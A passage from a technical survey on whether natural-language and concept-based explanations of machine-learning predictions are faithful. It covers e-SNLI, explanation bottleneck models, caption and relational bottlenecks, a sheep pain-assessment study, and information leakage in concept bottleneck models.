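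The annotators saw the correct label before they wrote their explanations. They had to highlight the words they considered essential and reuse at least half of them in the explanation. Each explanation therefore gives a person's reasons for a label they had been given. No classifier was involved, so a model that imitates these explanations learns why people would choose the label.

In the first design, predict-then-explain, an encoder turns the two sentences into one list of features. A classifier computes the label from these features, and a decoder writes the explanation from the same features plus the label. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

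L = α × L_label + (1 − α) × L_explanation

The first loss measures errors in the label, and the second measures how poorly the decoder predicts the human explanation. Camburu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9, and 0.6 gave the best label accuracy.

The second design, explain-then-predict, reverses the order. One network writes an explanation from the sentence pair, and a second network computes the label from that explanation alone. The researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

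| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention to single words | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Adding explanations to the ordinary classifier barely reduced its accuracy, but even when the label was right, about two thirds of the explanations were wrong. The order of prediction and explanation is not the only reason the lower rows have better explanations. Camburu and colleagues also selected the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the other two for how well they predicted human explanations.

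In predict-then-explain, the classifier and the decoder share an encoder, but this doesn't guarantee that the explanation gives the reasons for the prediction. Both losses adjust the encoder, so its features have to serve both tasks, and anything the explanation gets right about a particular input must come through those features or the label. But neither loss gets smaller when the explanation matches what the classifier used. During training, the decoder receives the correct label instead of the predicted one, so the explanation loss doesn't depend on the classifier's output. Changing α changes how much each task influences the encoder but doesn't connect the two tasks.

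The e-SNLI data show how a model can write a correct explanation beside a label it predicted from a shortcut. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in the second sentence of contradictory pairs, and a network given only the second sentence can get 67% of the labels right. Camburu and colleagues trained a decoder on the second sentence alone, and only about 7 of its first 100 explanations were correct. They take this as evidence that a model can't easily produce correct explanations from such shortcuts. That is true of a model given only the second sentence, but a joint model is given both, so its classifier can use the word "sleeping" while its decoder writes, correctly, that a person can't be sleeping and running at once.

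Researchers soon extended the method to images. *e-ViL* (2021) introduced a benchmark for systems that answer a question or judge a statement about an image and explain their answer. It also introduced e-SNLI-VE, a dataset of more than 430,000 items made by replacing the first sentence of each e-SNLI pair with the photograph it described. The dataset kept the e-SNLI explanations, which people had written about the caption, and 36% of them were incorrect for the image before filtering. Another dataset in the benchmark, VQA-X, includes explanations that anyone could guess from the answer without seeing the image, such as "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" for the answer "surfing".

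Human judges in *e-ViL* decide whether an explanation justifies the answer, given the image and the question. The benchmark's overall score gives zero to any explanation whose answer is wrong, even if the explanation accurately reports the misleading cue behind that answer.

### Adding a signal from the model itself

One response is to put the missing connection into the training loss. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation*, did this for a model that explains a label by selecting sentences from its input. Besides using the usual losses for label and explanation, training rewards the model if the label stays the same when it reads only the selected sentences, and penalizes it if the label also stays the same when it reads only the others. This raised agreement with human selections by up to one point on two datasets and not at all on a third.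 When the researchers left out the human examples and trained on signals of this kind alone, the selections agreed poorly with people's. The reward is easy to compute for selected sentences because one can delete them from the input, which isn't possible with a newly written explanation because it isn't part of the input.

Three more recent methods take the training signal from influential input words. The first two test faithfulness the same way. A program inserts a word into the input, and if the label changes, the new explanation should mention that word.

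In *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) first train a model to predict only labels. They use its attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, to find the most influential words, word pairs or phrase pairs. They connect these in a graph and feed the graph into an extra layer of a second model, which learns to produce the label and the human-written explanation together. They test the method with two language models, T5-large and BART-large, on e-SNLI and two datasets of common-sense questions, ComVE and ECQA.

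The largest reported gain is for BART on ComVE, where the share of all test items with an unfaithful explanation fell from 70.50% to 58.32%. An explanation can count as unfaithful only if an insertion changed the item's label, so this share also falls when labels change less often. Among items whose label changed, the unfaithful share fell only from 91.09% to 87.91%. Dividing the first pair of figures by the second shows that the label changed for about 77% of items before and 66% after. That drop accounts for roughly ten of the twelve percentage points. The improvement on e-SNLI is more convincing, because with phrase pairs and T5 the unfaithful share among items with a changed label fell from 47.70% to 33.25%. On ComVE, though, guiding T5 with word pairs or phrase pairs raised the overall rate from 68.96% to more than 76%.

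Another weakness is that the influential words come from the first model, while users receive the label and explanation from the second, which may rely on different words. The quality of the highlights also limits the quality of the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis that includes this work, reports that incomplete highlights carry over into the text in a related fact-checking system called CLUE. The version of CLUE that steered the model's attention towards the highlighted phrases was more faithful, but people found the version that only listed the phrases in the prompt more helpful.

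*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) describes a method that requires no training. A language model answers a question and explains its answer. Then, for up to three rounds, it receives feedback on the explanation and rewrites it. The feedback is either the model's own written critique or a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer. The list can come from attention weights, gradients or asking the model. Wang and Atanasova tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 items from each of ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI.

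Among items whose label changed, an average of 54.81% of explanations were unfaithful at the start. Written critiques lowered this to 47.58%, and word lists based on attention lowered it to 36.02%. Asking the model for the list lowered it nearly as much, to 37.23%, so the models may have some ability to identify the words that influenced them.

Part of this gain is easy to get, however, because an explanation passes the test if the inserted word appears anywhere in it, and the feedback prompts the model to mention more input words. The explanations also grew longer with each round, and one that copied the whole input would always pass. Length alone can't explain the gain, since the written critiques produced the longest explanations and the smallest gain. But the test doesn't distinguish giving the inserted word as a reason from only repeating it. The answer is also fixed before the first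 round, so rewriting can improve the explanation but can't make the answer depend on it.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, replaced the human explanations in the training data with ones built from the model's own behaviour. For each input, they blanked out one word at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell:

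influence of word w = p(label | full input) − p(label | input without w)

The word with the largest influence on the prediction became the explanation, which was written in three styles: naming the word, repeating the input with the word blanked out, and replacing the word with one that should reverse the prediction. Two versions of the language model Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were then fine-tuned on 50,000 such examples for each style and task. The tasks were classifying tweets by sentiment, news stories by topic, and the sentence pairs used in e-SNLI.

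An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's label. These are the shares of explanations that were faithful for the larger model on sentiment, and the score of the constructed training examples.

| Style | Before training | After training | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 0.140 | 0.255 | 0.304 |
| Blank it out | 0.110 | 0.204 | 0.304 |
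| Replace it | 0.303 | 0.595 | 0.435 |

As the last column shows, removing even the most influential word changes the label less than a third of the time, because many predictions depend on several words. A score of 0.255 is therefore close to the most that naming one word can achieve. Training on correct labels alone brought little or no improvement, so the gain came from the explanations. The gain also carried over between styles. On sentiment, a model trained only to name words became better at blanking them out and replacing them. A few combinations got worse. For example, the smaller model's score for naming words on news topics fell from 0.248 to 0.199.

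These explanations are single words or edited inputs, unlike the free-form sentences in e-SNLI. Training also changed the classifier they explain. After the larger model learned to name words, its accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7%, although Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy. Its faithfulness score on the same task rose from 0.185 to 0.281. Some of that rise could have come from the classifier becoming less certain, which would make its label easier to change by removing any word.

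## Can the label be computed from the sentence itself?

The explain-then-predict design that Camburu and colleagues tried on e-SNLI computes the label from the explanation alone. For images, a captioning network g writes a sentence e about the photograph x, and a classifier f receives only that sentence:

e = g(x),  y = f(e)

This is a concept bottleneck with a sentence in place of the concept values. If f has no other input, nothing the sentence omits can affect the label. *Seeing in Words* (2023) describes an early image classifier whose features are text. *Reading Is Believing* (2024) reports better accuracy with such a model than with two strong image classifiers, ResNet and Vision Transformer, although researchers generally expected these models to be inaccurate because a caption leaves out much of the picture.

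### Training a captioner to explain

In *Explanation Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi and Nishida (2024) trained the captioner and the classifier together. Their explanation bottleneck model (XBM) has a vision encoder that turns the image into features, a text decoder that writes a sentence from those features, and a classifier that predicts the label. The encoder and decoder come from BLIP, a model already trained to caption images. Training the XBM requires labelled images but no human explanations or list of concepts.

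The decoder can learn from classification errors only if gradients can pass back through the sentence. Picking a word blocks them, which is why Hendricks and colleagues needed reinforcement learning for their bird descriptions. Yamaguchi and Nishida use Gumbel-softmax sampling instead. During training, the decoder passes on a weighted mix of all the words in its vocabulary at each position:

weights = softmax((log p + random noise) / τ)

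Here p is the decoder's probability for each word, and the noise makes the result behave like a random draw. A higher temperature τ mixes the words more evenly. Suppose the decoder gives "yellow" a probability of 0.6, "green" 0.3 and "brown" 0.1. Ignoring the noise, a temperature of 10 produces a mix of 36% yellow, 34% green and 30% brown, and a temperature of 0.1 produces 99.9% yellow. The weights change smoothly with p, so gradients can pass through them. Training starts at a temperature of 10 and gradually lowers it. For a new image, the decoder writes ordinary words instead of mixes.

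The classification loss doesn't require those words to be readable. When Yamaguchi and Nishida trained on it alone, the text collapsed. The explanation for a yellow-bellied flycatcher was a string of 2s, and for a lynx it was the word "when" over and over. Their remedy is explanation distillation. A frozen copy of the original captioner writes a reference caption for each training image, and the loss penalises the decoder for giving that caption a low probability:

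loss = L_cls + λ × R_int,  R_int = −log p(reference caption | x)

L_cls is the classification loss, and λ, usually 0.1, sets the weight of the penalty. With distillation, the caption for the flycatcher became "a small green and yellow bird perched on a wire fence". The original caption had mentioned the fence but no colours, so training added detail that helps with classification. The penalty only keeps the text close to an ordinary caption, which makes the sentence fluent but doesn't tie it to the basis for the classifier's prediction.

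The table shows accuracy in percent. All four models use BLIP's image encoder.

| Model | Bird | Aircraft | Car | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network without explanations | 83.48 | 77.86 | 90.08 | 65.21 |
| Label-free CBM | 77.74 | 44.47 | 77.91 | 64.28 |
| XBM | 80.99 | 74.09 | 89.47 | 67.83 |
| XBM without distillation | 61.94 | 70.78 | 86.59 | 66.58 |

The XBM beat the label-free CBM on every dataset, and by almost 30 points on aircraft, where Yamaguchi and Nishida suspect that the CBM's list of concepts was inadequate. But the comparison favours the XBM, because its classifier also receives the image features h(x):

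y = f(h(x), e)

Yamaguchi and Nishida added them to make up for whatever the sentence misses. They let information bypass the sentence, which the label-free CBM doesn't allow. The last row suggests how much information they can carry. On ImageNet, the version with collapsed text was only about one point less accurate than the version with readable sentences, and it still beat the ordinary image network.

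### Is the sentence the reason?

Yamaguchi and Nishida tested whether the prediction depends on the sentence by replacing each sentence with random tokens (words and pieces of words) of the same length. Accuracy on Bird fell from 80.99% to 44.42%. They conclude that the prediction largely depends on the explanation's content, and the drop does show that the classifier responds to the text. But random tokens hold no information about the bird, and guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time, so nearly all of the remaining 44% must come from the image features.

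The classifier may also rely on the sentence less than the drop suggests. It never saw random tokens in training, so besides removing the description, they could disrupt its use of the image features. When the researchers used human descriptions of the birds instead, accuracy rose only slightly, to 82.21%.

A fairer test would be to swap in a fluent sentence about a different picture. Yamaguchi, Nishida and Chijiwa (2025), in *Rationale-Enhanced Decoding for Multi-modal Chain-of-Thought*, did this with general vision-language models that wrote out their reasoning about an image before answering a question. One of them, Gemma-3-12B, answered 41.76% of questions correctly with its own reasoning and 41.75% with reasoning about an unrelated image and question. Without the image in the final step, the same swap lowered accuracy from 37.87% to 16.21%. These models were not trained to classify from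 their own text, so an XBM may behave differently. Still, the result shows that a model can make almost no use of its explanation when the image is available.

Yamaguchi and Nishida also trained XBMs without the bypass, using either BLIP or LLaVA, a larger vision-language model. "Frozen" means they trained only the classifier, not the captioner.

| Captioner | Bird, text only | Bird, text and image | ImageNet, text only | ImageNet, text and image |
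|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, frozen | 5.53 | 68.03 | 9.97 | 56.04 |
| BLIP, trained | 19.52 | 80.99 | 18.26 | 67.83 |
| LLaVA v1.5, frozen | 75.20 | 75.67 | 64.01 | 70.21 |
| LLaVA v1.5, trained | 80.87 | 83.07 | 71.41 | 72.95 |

With BLIP, the sentence can't be the main reason for most of the correct labels. On Bird, real sentences alone gave less than half the accuracy of image features paired with random tokens. This is unsurprising because many species are small green and yellow birds.

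With LLaVA, the classifier is only about two points less accurate when it uses text alone than when it uses text and image together. A designer can therefore remove the image features with little loss of accuracy, leaving the sentence as the classifier's only source of information about the image. This result doesn't show that the version with both inputs relies on its sentences, because its image features might be enough on their own.

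### When the sentence names the class

The XBM loss doesn't penalise the decoder for writing the species name. LLaVA may already recognise many species, since a classifier using its captions reached 75.20% accuracy on 200 bird species before LLaVA was trained for the task. "This is a red-headed woodpecker" would be an ideal input for the classifier, and a faithful explanation, since the name would have produced the label. But the captioner would have done all the recognition, and a reader wouldn't learn whether the red head mattered. Some of the BLIP version's sentences come close to naming the class, with "furry feline" for a lynx and "seagull" for a California gull. Common scores for explanations don't catch the problem either. According to *RORA* (2024), explanations that only restate the label can score higher than human ones.

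*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) removes class names from the captions used for classification. A frozen vision-language model writes several captions for each image, using a prompt that asks for visible attributes and discourages naming. A program then replaces any remaining class names and broader category terms with a phrase such as "the object". A text classifier scores each caption and averages the results. It reached 76.92% on the bird dataset and 73.90% on ImageNet without receiving any image features. On a dataset of flowers, it reached 84.23%, compared with 94.40% for the label-free CBM, so some distinctions are apparently lost when images are described in words.

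Cagliyan and colleagues call this design "leakage-free" by construction because the classifier can't train a frozen captioner to pass on hidden signals. But censoring removes only the species name, and the captioner can still base its description on the species it recognizes. Like the decoder of Hendricks and colleagues, it may write "red head" for a young woodpecker whose head is still brown. The label would then depend on the words "red head", as the explanation implies, but those words would come from the captioner's prediction of the species.

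One argument against writing the explanation first is that an explanation should depend on the predicted label as well as the input. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) makes this argument and found that explanations written from the input alone were of lower quality. Camburu and colleagues found the reverse on e-SNLI when they graded explanations by hand. The argument seems stronger for captions, which describe the whole scene without regard to what separates one class from another.

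### Which words mattered?

In a linear CBM, each concept's contribution to the label is known. Systems that generate sentences end with another neural network, and the sentence doesn't show which of its words affected the label. XBMs provide attention scores to indicate this. For the flycatcher, the phrase about the bird scored 0.39, the leaves 0.32 and the wire fence 0.21. The classifier may have relied on the background, or attention may be a poor measure of influence, and the scores alone can't show which.

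Cagliyan and colleagues instead delete a phrase and measure how far the score of the class falls:

importance = max(0, score with the phrase − score without it)

This is closer to a concept contribution because it comes from an intervention on the text. However, the formula turns every negative result into zero, so a phrase that counted against the label gets the same score as one that had no effect. An explanation built from these scores therefore couldn't use "despite" to introduce evidence against the label.

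For the 20 classes with the most errors in each of three datasets, the researchers also inserted the top-ranked phrase for the correct class into every caption, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. This shows that a user can change the label by editing the caption. But the researchers had to know the correct class to choose the phrase, and the accuracy figures don't depend on whether the phrase was true of the photograph.

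### Information a reader would not notice

A text-only classifier can also rely on wording that seems unimportant to people. Suppose joint training led the decoder to write "perched" for flycatchers and "sitting" for warblers. The classifier could use that difference to tell the birds apart, though a reader would take both words as ordinary description. Explanation distillation limits such patterns but doesn't rule them out, since both words are normal in captions.

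The same risk arises with natural language autoencoders, which turn a network's internal activations into text from which a second model reconstructs the activations. The training objective would allow this text to become a private code, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) keeps it readable by first training on summaries and then penalising changes in style. The descriptions can still contain false details. For example, if the original text refers to a dynasty, the description may wrongly claim that it mentions a particular king. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the growth of such errors by having the second model predict a range of possible activations instead of a single one.

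Text can also carry information by quoting its source. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of the autoencoder that received activations from 12 consecutive positions and copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for the usual version. Given only the last 12 source tokens and no description, a reconstructor recovered 64% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 80% for the full system. The copied words could therefore account for much of the reconstruction without describing anything, although the researchers did not consider this a major problem in their evaluations.

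One possible safeguard is to reward captions for being useful in many ways. *CapRL* (2025) gives a caption a higher reward if a language model that can't see the image can use the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about it. A hidden code for one label would help little with questions about colours, positions and objects.

Even a useful summary can be partly wrong. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) had one language model summarise a student's past answers and another predict new answers from the summary alone. They trained the first model by rewarding summaries that led to accurate predictions. One simulated student was programmed to fail at calculations involving 6, but the summary reported trouble multiplying by "6 or 7". The second model's predictions for that student therefore relied on a summary that was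 wrong about 7.

### What CLIP-Score and perplexity measure

Yamaguchi and Nishida evaluated their explanations with two automatic scores. CLIP-Score measures how well a text matches an image, and perplexity measures how poorly the language model GPT-2 predicts the text, so fluent text has low perplexity. On Bird, the XBM had a CLIP-Score of 0.794, compared with 0.690 for the label-free CBM. But the untrained captioner already scored 0.754. A caption that mentions the fence and leaves in a photograph will match it well, whether or not they help identify the bird.

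Neither CLIP-Score nor perplexity takes the classifier into account. On Bird, the BLIP version with image features and the text-only version had nearly the same CLIP-Scores (0.794 and 0.791) and perplexities (167 and 169), even though the text-only version had to use its sentences and the other could draw on the image directly. The scores measure whether an explanation fits the picture and reads well, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

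### Answering questions from written evidence

An earlier system applied the same idea to questions about images. In *Dynamic Clue Bottlenecks*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) collected about 1,700 questions for which people had written visual clues, statements that support the answer without revealing it. They trained BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, to write such clues. Given a photograph of an aeroplane and asked whether it is landing or taking off, the model might write "The nose of the plane is pointed up." A separate language model then rates how strongly the clues support each candidate answer on a scale from 1 to 9, and the system picks the answer with the highest rating.

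The system scored 74.8% on the researchers' own test questions, compared with 71.48% for a version of BLIP-2 trained to answer directly. On samples of 300 questions from two standard benchmarks, it scored slightly lower than BLIP-2, with 57.78% against 58.11% on one and 40% against 42% on the other.

The final model doesn't receive the image, but its candidate answers come from the version of BLIP-2 that answers directly, which has already used the image to narrow the choice. The clues don't show how it did this. They also sometimes state the answer, despite the training examples. Asked whether a stove was gas or electric, the system wrote both "The stove is electric" and "The stove is gas", then chose gas, which was wrong. A user can at least see from the contradiction that there was an error.

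The newest successor needs no training. In Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, a vision-language model writes up to five relations, such as "pancake, is on, plate", and gives each an importance score from 0 to 1. The same model then answers without the image. It computes a separate probability for each possible next word y from each relation r and the question q, and multiplies them:

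p(y) ∝ p(y | r₁, q)^w₁ × p(y | r₂, q)^w₂ × …

The weights w come from applying a softmax to the importance scores. The calculation uses them directly, so they affect the result as well as describing what mattered. However, the softmax compresses the differences between scores. In the pancake example, scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 become weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Even a relation with a score of 0 gets more than a third of the weight of one with a score of 1, so a user who reads the scores as weights would overestimate the differences between relations.

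With the model Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping in relations from unrelated examples cut accuracy on questions about photographs from 54.98% to 12.39%. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the image available, accuracy fell from 51.96% to 26.10%. Yamaguchi and Nishida interpret the larger drop as evidence that the model depends more on the explanation. But a baseline that also answered without the image, using a list of concepts, still got 24.06% after the swap. It couldn't use the image to get around the swapped concepts, so its correct answers must have come from the question, chance or accidental overlap with the unrelated concepts. The size of a drop therefore doesn't directly measure how much a model depends on its explanation.

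Removing the image also lowered scores. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.73% when it answered directly, about six points more than with the relations, and Gemma3-12B scored 44.17% directly and 17.42% with the relations. The design does not prevent the relations from containing the answer. In the pancake example, the question asked which food was on the plate near the fork, and all three relations began with "pancake".

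## Why can a fluent explanation miss what drove the prediction?

A sentence built on concept values explains a prediction only if those values drive the label and represent the concepts they are named for, and if the sentence states them correctly. A MedCBR narrative can describe the concept values accurately even if they have no effect on the diagnosis. In the woodpecker example, the values do determine the label, but the sentence about the tree trunk misstates them.

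### Clinical terms that had no effect

*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) shows both failures in detail in a study of pain in sheep. The researchers wanted to give farm workers a pain assessment with reasons. They used an established clinical scale on which the signs of pain are partly closed eyes, rotated or flipped ears, and a muzzle tensed from a shallow U into a V. Their photographs show 334 sheep faces with no pain, 126 with moderate pain and 24 with severe pain.

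Their first model crops the eyes, ears and nose from a photograph and turns each crop into features. It also stores 12 short clinical descriptions, four per body part, as lists of numbers from a frozen text encoder. For each crop, an attention layer assigns weights to the four relevant descriptions, averages them using those weights, and adds the result to the crop's features:

z = h + γ × u

Here h is the crop's features, u is the weighted average of the descriptions, and γ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. The classifier computes the pain level from z.

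The usual evidence looked good. The attention maps had a clear anatomical structure, the gate stayed open at an average of 0.411, and the generated sentences named clinical signs. Then the researchers removed one description at a time and recomputed the prediction. The score of the predicted class changed by about 0.0001, while the scores themselves were roughly between 1 and 10. They also checked whether the leading cue in each region pointed towards the predicted pain level. It did in only 28 of 86 regions, or 32.6%. (The abstract calls this the most-attended cue, and the results section calls it the cue with the largest measured effect.)

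The anatomical structure in the maps came from a fixed rule that allowed eye crops to attend only to eye descriptions, and likewise for ears and noses. Within each group of four, the weights were all close to 0.25, so u was almost the same for every photograph. Adding a nearly constant u to the features does no harm, so training did not push the gate to close. It also did not push u to be informative, because h already contained what the classifier needed and reached it without passing through u.

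Removing one description leaves three others, so this test can't rule out that the descriptions mattered as a group. The researchers therefore also trained a version with no descriptions at all. They compared the versions using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the predictions would match the labels if the two were unrelated but kept their own frequencies. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A model that always answers "no pain" is right for 69% of these photographs, but its chance agreement is also 69%, so its kappa is 0. Without the descriptions, the model's kappa rose from 0.578 to 0.595, so it did at least as well without the vocabulary its explanations use.

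A bypass can make even a simple linear classifier uninformative. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe an extreme case in which one unnamed neuron beside the concepts already encodes the label. The weights show how the classifier reaches its answer, but the answer has nothing to do with the concepts. A linear classifier can need a bypass even when the concepts contain all the necessary information. For example, if the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two can compute it.

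### Values that matter but have the wrong names

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed the bypass. Their concept bottleneck scores each crop against eight named states, such as "ear rotated" or "eye partly closed", and the scores for one crop add up to 1. It keeps the highest score for each state, and a linear classifier computes the pain level from those eight numbers alone. Training uses the pain labels and human labels for the state of each eye, ear and nose.

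This version had a kappa of 0.524, compared with 0.578 for the attention model and 0.609 for a plain image model without explanations. The researchers put the drop in kappa at 0.05 to 0.10. This estimate is rough, since kappa for these models typically varied by 0.05 to 0.08 from one test split to another.

Next they trained the bottleneck without the human labels for the states. Kappa stayed at 0.528, but concept accuracy, the share of regions given the correct state, fell from 0.801 to 0.109, so the eight numbers no longer represented the concepts they were named after. Every prediction still depended entirely on those numbers, and a test that changed one of them would have found an effect.

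A fluent explanation can miss what drove the prediction because training on the pain labels only requires eight numbers that separate the pain levels. Suppose one value detects flat ears and has a weight of −1 for pain, and another detects rotated ears and has a weight of +1. If the two detectors and their weights are swapped but the names stay where they are, every prediction stays the same, but the explanation reports "ear rotated" whenever the ears are flat. The pain loss is the same in both versions. Freezing the text encoder doesn't prevent this, because training still adjusts the layer that matches crops to text, and that layer can match a flat ear to the words for a rotated one.

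The trained bottleneck's score of 0.801 is lower than the 0.869 it would get by always guessing the most common state for each body part (flat ears, open eyes or a relaxed nose), which was correct for 1,687 of the 1,941 labelled regions. Guessing this way would never detect a sign of pain. The bottleneck's results for individual states are more informative. It recognised 58.7% of the partly closed eyes and 97.5% of the open ones. Given the number of each in the data, about four in five of its "partly closed" labels were correct, which is good evidence that this concept roughly matches its name.

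The nose values are much worse. The bottleneck recognised only 24.3% of relaxed noses and gave the rest one of the two labels for a tense muzzle. The researchers point out that the bottleneck found the milder tense state at 3.5 times its base rate, but a detector that labels so many noses tense will get some right by chance.

The most severe nose state, "extended V", occurs once in the dataset. In the first twelve test photographs, the bottleneck assigned it to six of the eleven noses. All six were actually relaxed and belonged to sheep that the bottleneck predicted to be free of pain. One explanation described "a strongly tense sheep muzzle forming an extended V shape" and gave the prediction as no pain. It reported the bottleneck's value correctly, and that value did raise the "no pain" score by 0.306. But the "extended V" detector had learned some visual cue that is common in healthy sheep,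 not the sign of severe pain it was named after.

For another photograph in the same study, the explanation misreported what the bottleneck had found. The sheep was in moderate pain, and the bottleneck correctly scored one eye as partly closed, which lowered the score for "no pain" by 0.120. The other regions outweighed it, and the model predicted "no pain". The printed sentence described the eyes as wide open. (This account follows the figure's caption, which matches the printed sentence. The main text describes the photograph differently.) The sentence therefore left out the only finding against the prediction, which might have made a farm worker look again.

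In this design, the sign of a contribution can change even when the predictions don't. For "no pain", the reported weights are +0.248 for an open eye and −0.248 for a partly closed one. If a photograph shows one eye, the two scores add up to 1, so adding 1 to both weights and subtracting 1 from the constant changes no prediction. But both weights are then positive, and a template would print "because of the partly closed eye" instead of "despite the partly closed eye". The researchers avoid this by centring the weights within each body part before interpreting them.

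The model also mixes information between neighbouring regions before it scores them, so the score for an eye depends partly on the ears and nose. Without this step, concept accuracy rose to 0.911 but kappa fell to 0.446. Whole-face information helps predict pain, but it makes "eye partly closed" less specific to the eye.

### Leakage

A concept value can have the right name and still carry extra information about the label. Suppose a classifier has to tell northern cardinals from summer tanagers, and its only concept is "red head", which is true of the males of both species. The network gives cardinals a value of about 0.95 and tanagers about 0.85. A linear classifier can then use this rule:

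score for cardinal − score for tanager = 10 × (value − 0.9)

The result is +0.5 for a cardinal and −0.5 for a tanager, so every label is correct. The explanation for both birds is "because it has a red head", which can't be the reason for choosing one over the other. The classifier distinguishes them by the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, which the explanation doesn't mention. Rounding both values to 1 removes the leakage, but also makes the two birds indistinguishable.

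In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration that a predicted concept value can carry information beyond the concept itself. Using the same knee X-rays as Koh and colleagues, they compared bottlenecks that had a single concept with a classifier that received the true label for that concept. For one concept, the typical error in the arthritis grade was 0.80 with the true label but 0.44 with a bottleneck trained jointly on concept and grade, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A value that contained only the concept could not have done so much better than the concept's true label.

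When they trained the concept detector first, without the grades, the error was 0.75, close to that of the true label. This suggested that joint training caused the leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage without joint training. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so they should have been useless, and guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that received the detector's probabilities for the two concepts was right 69% of the time. A concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the detector's decision boundary, so even two probabilities close to zero carry information about the digit's shape.

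Rounding the values is an obvious but incomplete remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back to about 0.5 on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount of information about simple images.

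Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two bottleneck models on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and label correctly. They then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones. One model did as well as a classifier trained on the true values. The other fell 67 percentage points short, because its classifier had relied on patterns in the predicted values that the true values don't have. The two models could still give identical explanations.

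### Missing concepts

Leakage is especially likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept on the list describes. Training can then encode information about the spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also change that information, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to the grade. Leakage increased in 14 of 15 kinds of model when the researchers removed concepts from several datasets, and in 7 of 9 when the label depended on the concepts in a way that a linear classifier couldn't compute.

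Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage can almost fully make up for a missing concept. In their artificial task, the label was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts had an AUROC (the ranking measure used for MedCBR) of 0.875, while the bottleneck had 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two values also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent. An explanation of the bottleneck's predictions could include only two of the three factors.

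Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage identified 47.61% of birds correctly. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73.31%. Its training also penalized wrong labels predicted with all the concepts set to their true values, which encourages the classifier to use the concepts properly. On average, 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in the leak-free model, compared with 4.45 for two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point.

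This is a good argument for using such a model and letting users correct its concepts, but a weaker one for trusting a sentence about it. The comparison covers only the five largest weights, but 500 unnamed values that each contribute 0.01 would add 5 to a score, more than the whole woodpecker total in the worked example. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either, but that seems wrong if the question is faithfulness. The leak-free model makes more mistakes, but its concept values account for each prediction it makes, including the mistakes. A faithful sentence about the leaky model would have to add that the prediction also depended on unnamed information.

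### Correlated concepts

If two concepts nearly always occur together, training does little to teach a detector to tell them apart. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) use the example of a cherry, explained by "red fruit" and "circular fruit". A detector named "red fruit" may have learned to respond to round fruit, or to the bowl that usually holds the fruit. Raman and colleagues changed parts of the input irrelevant to a concept and found that the concept's value often changed too.

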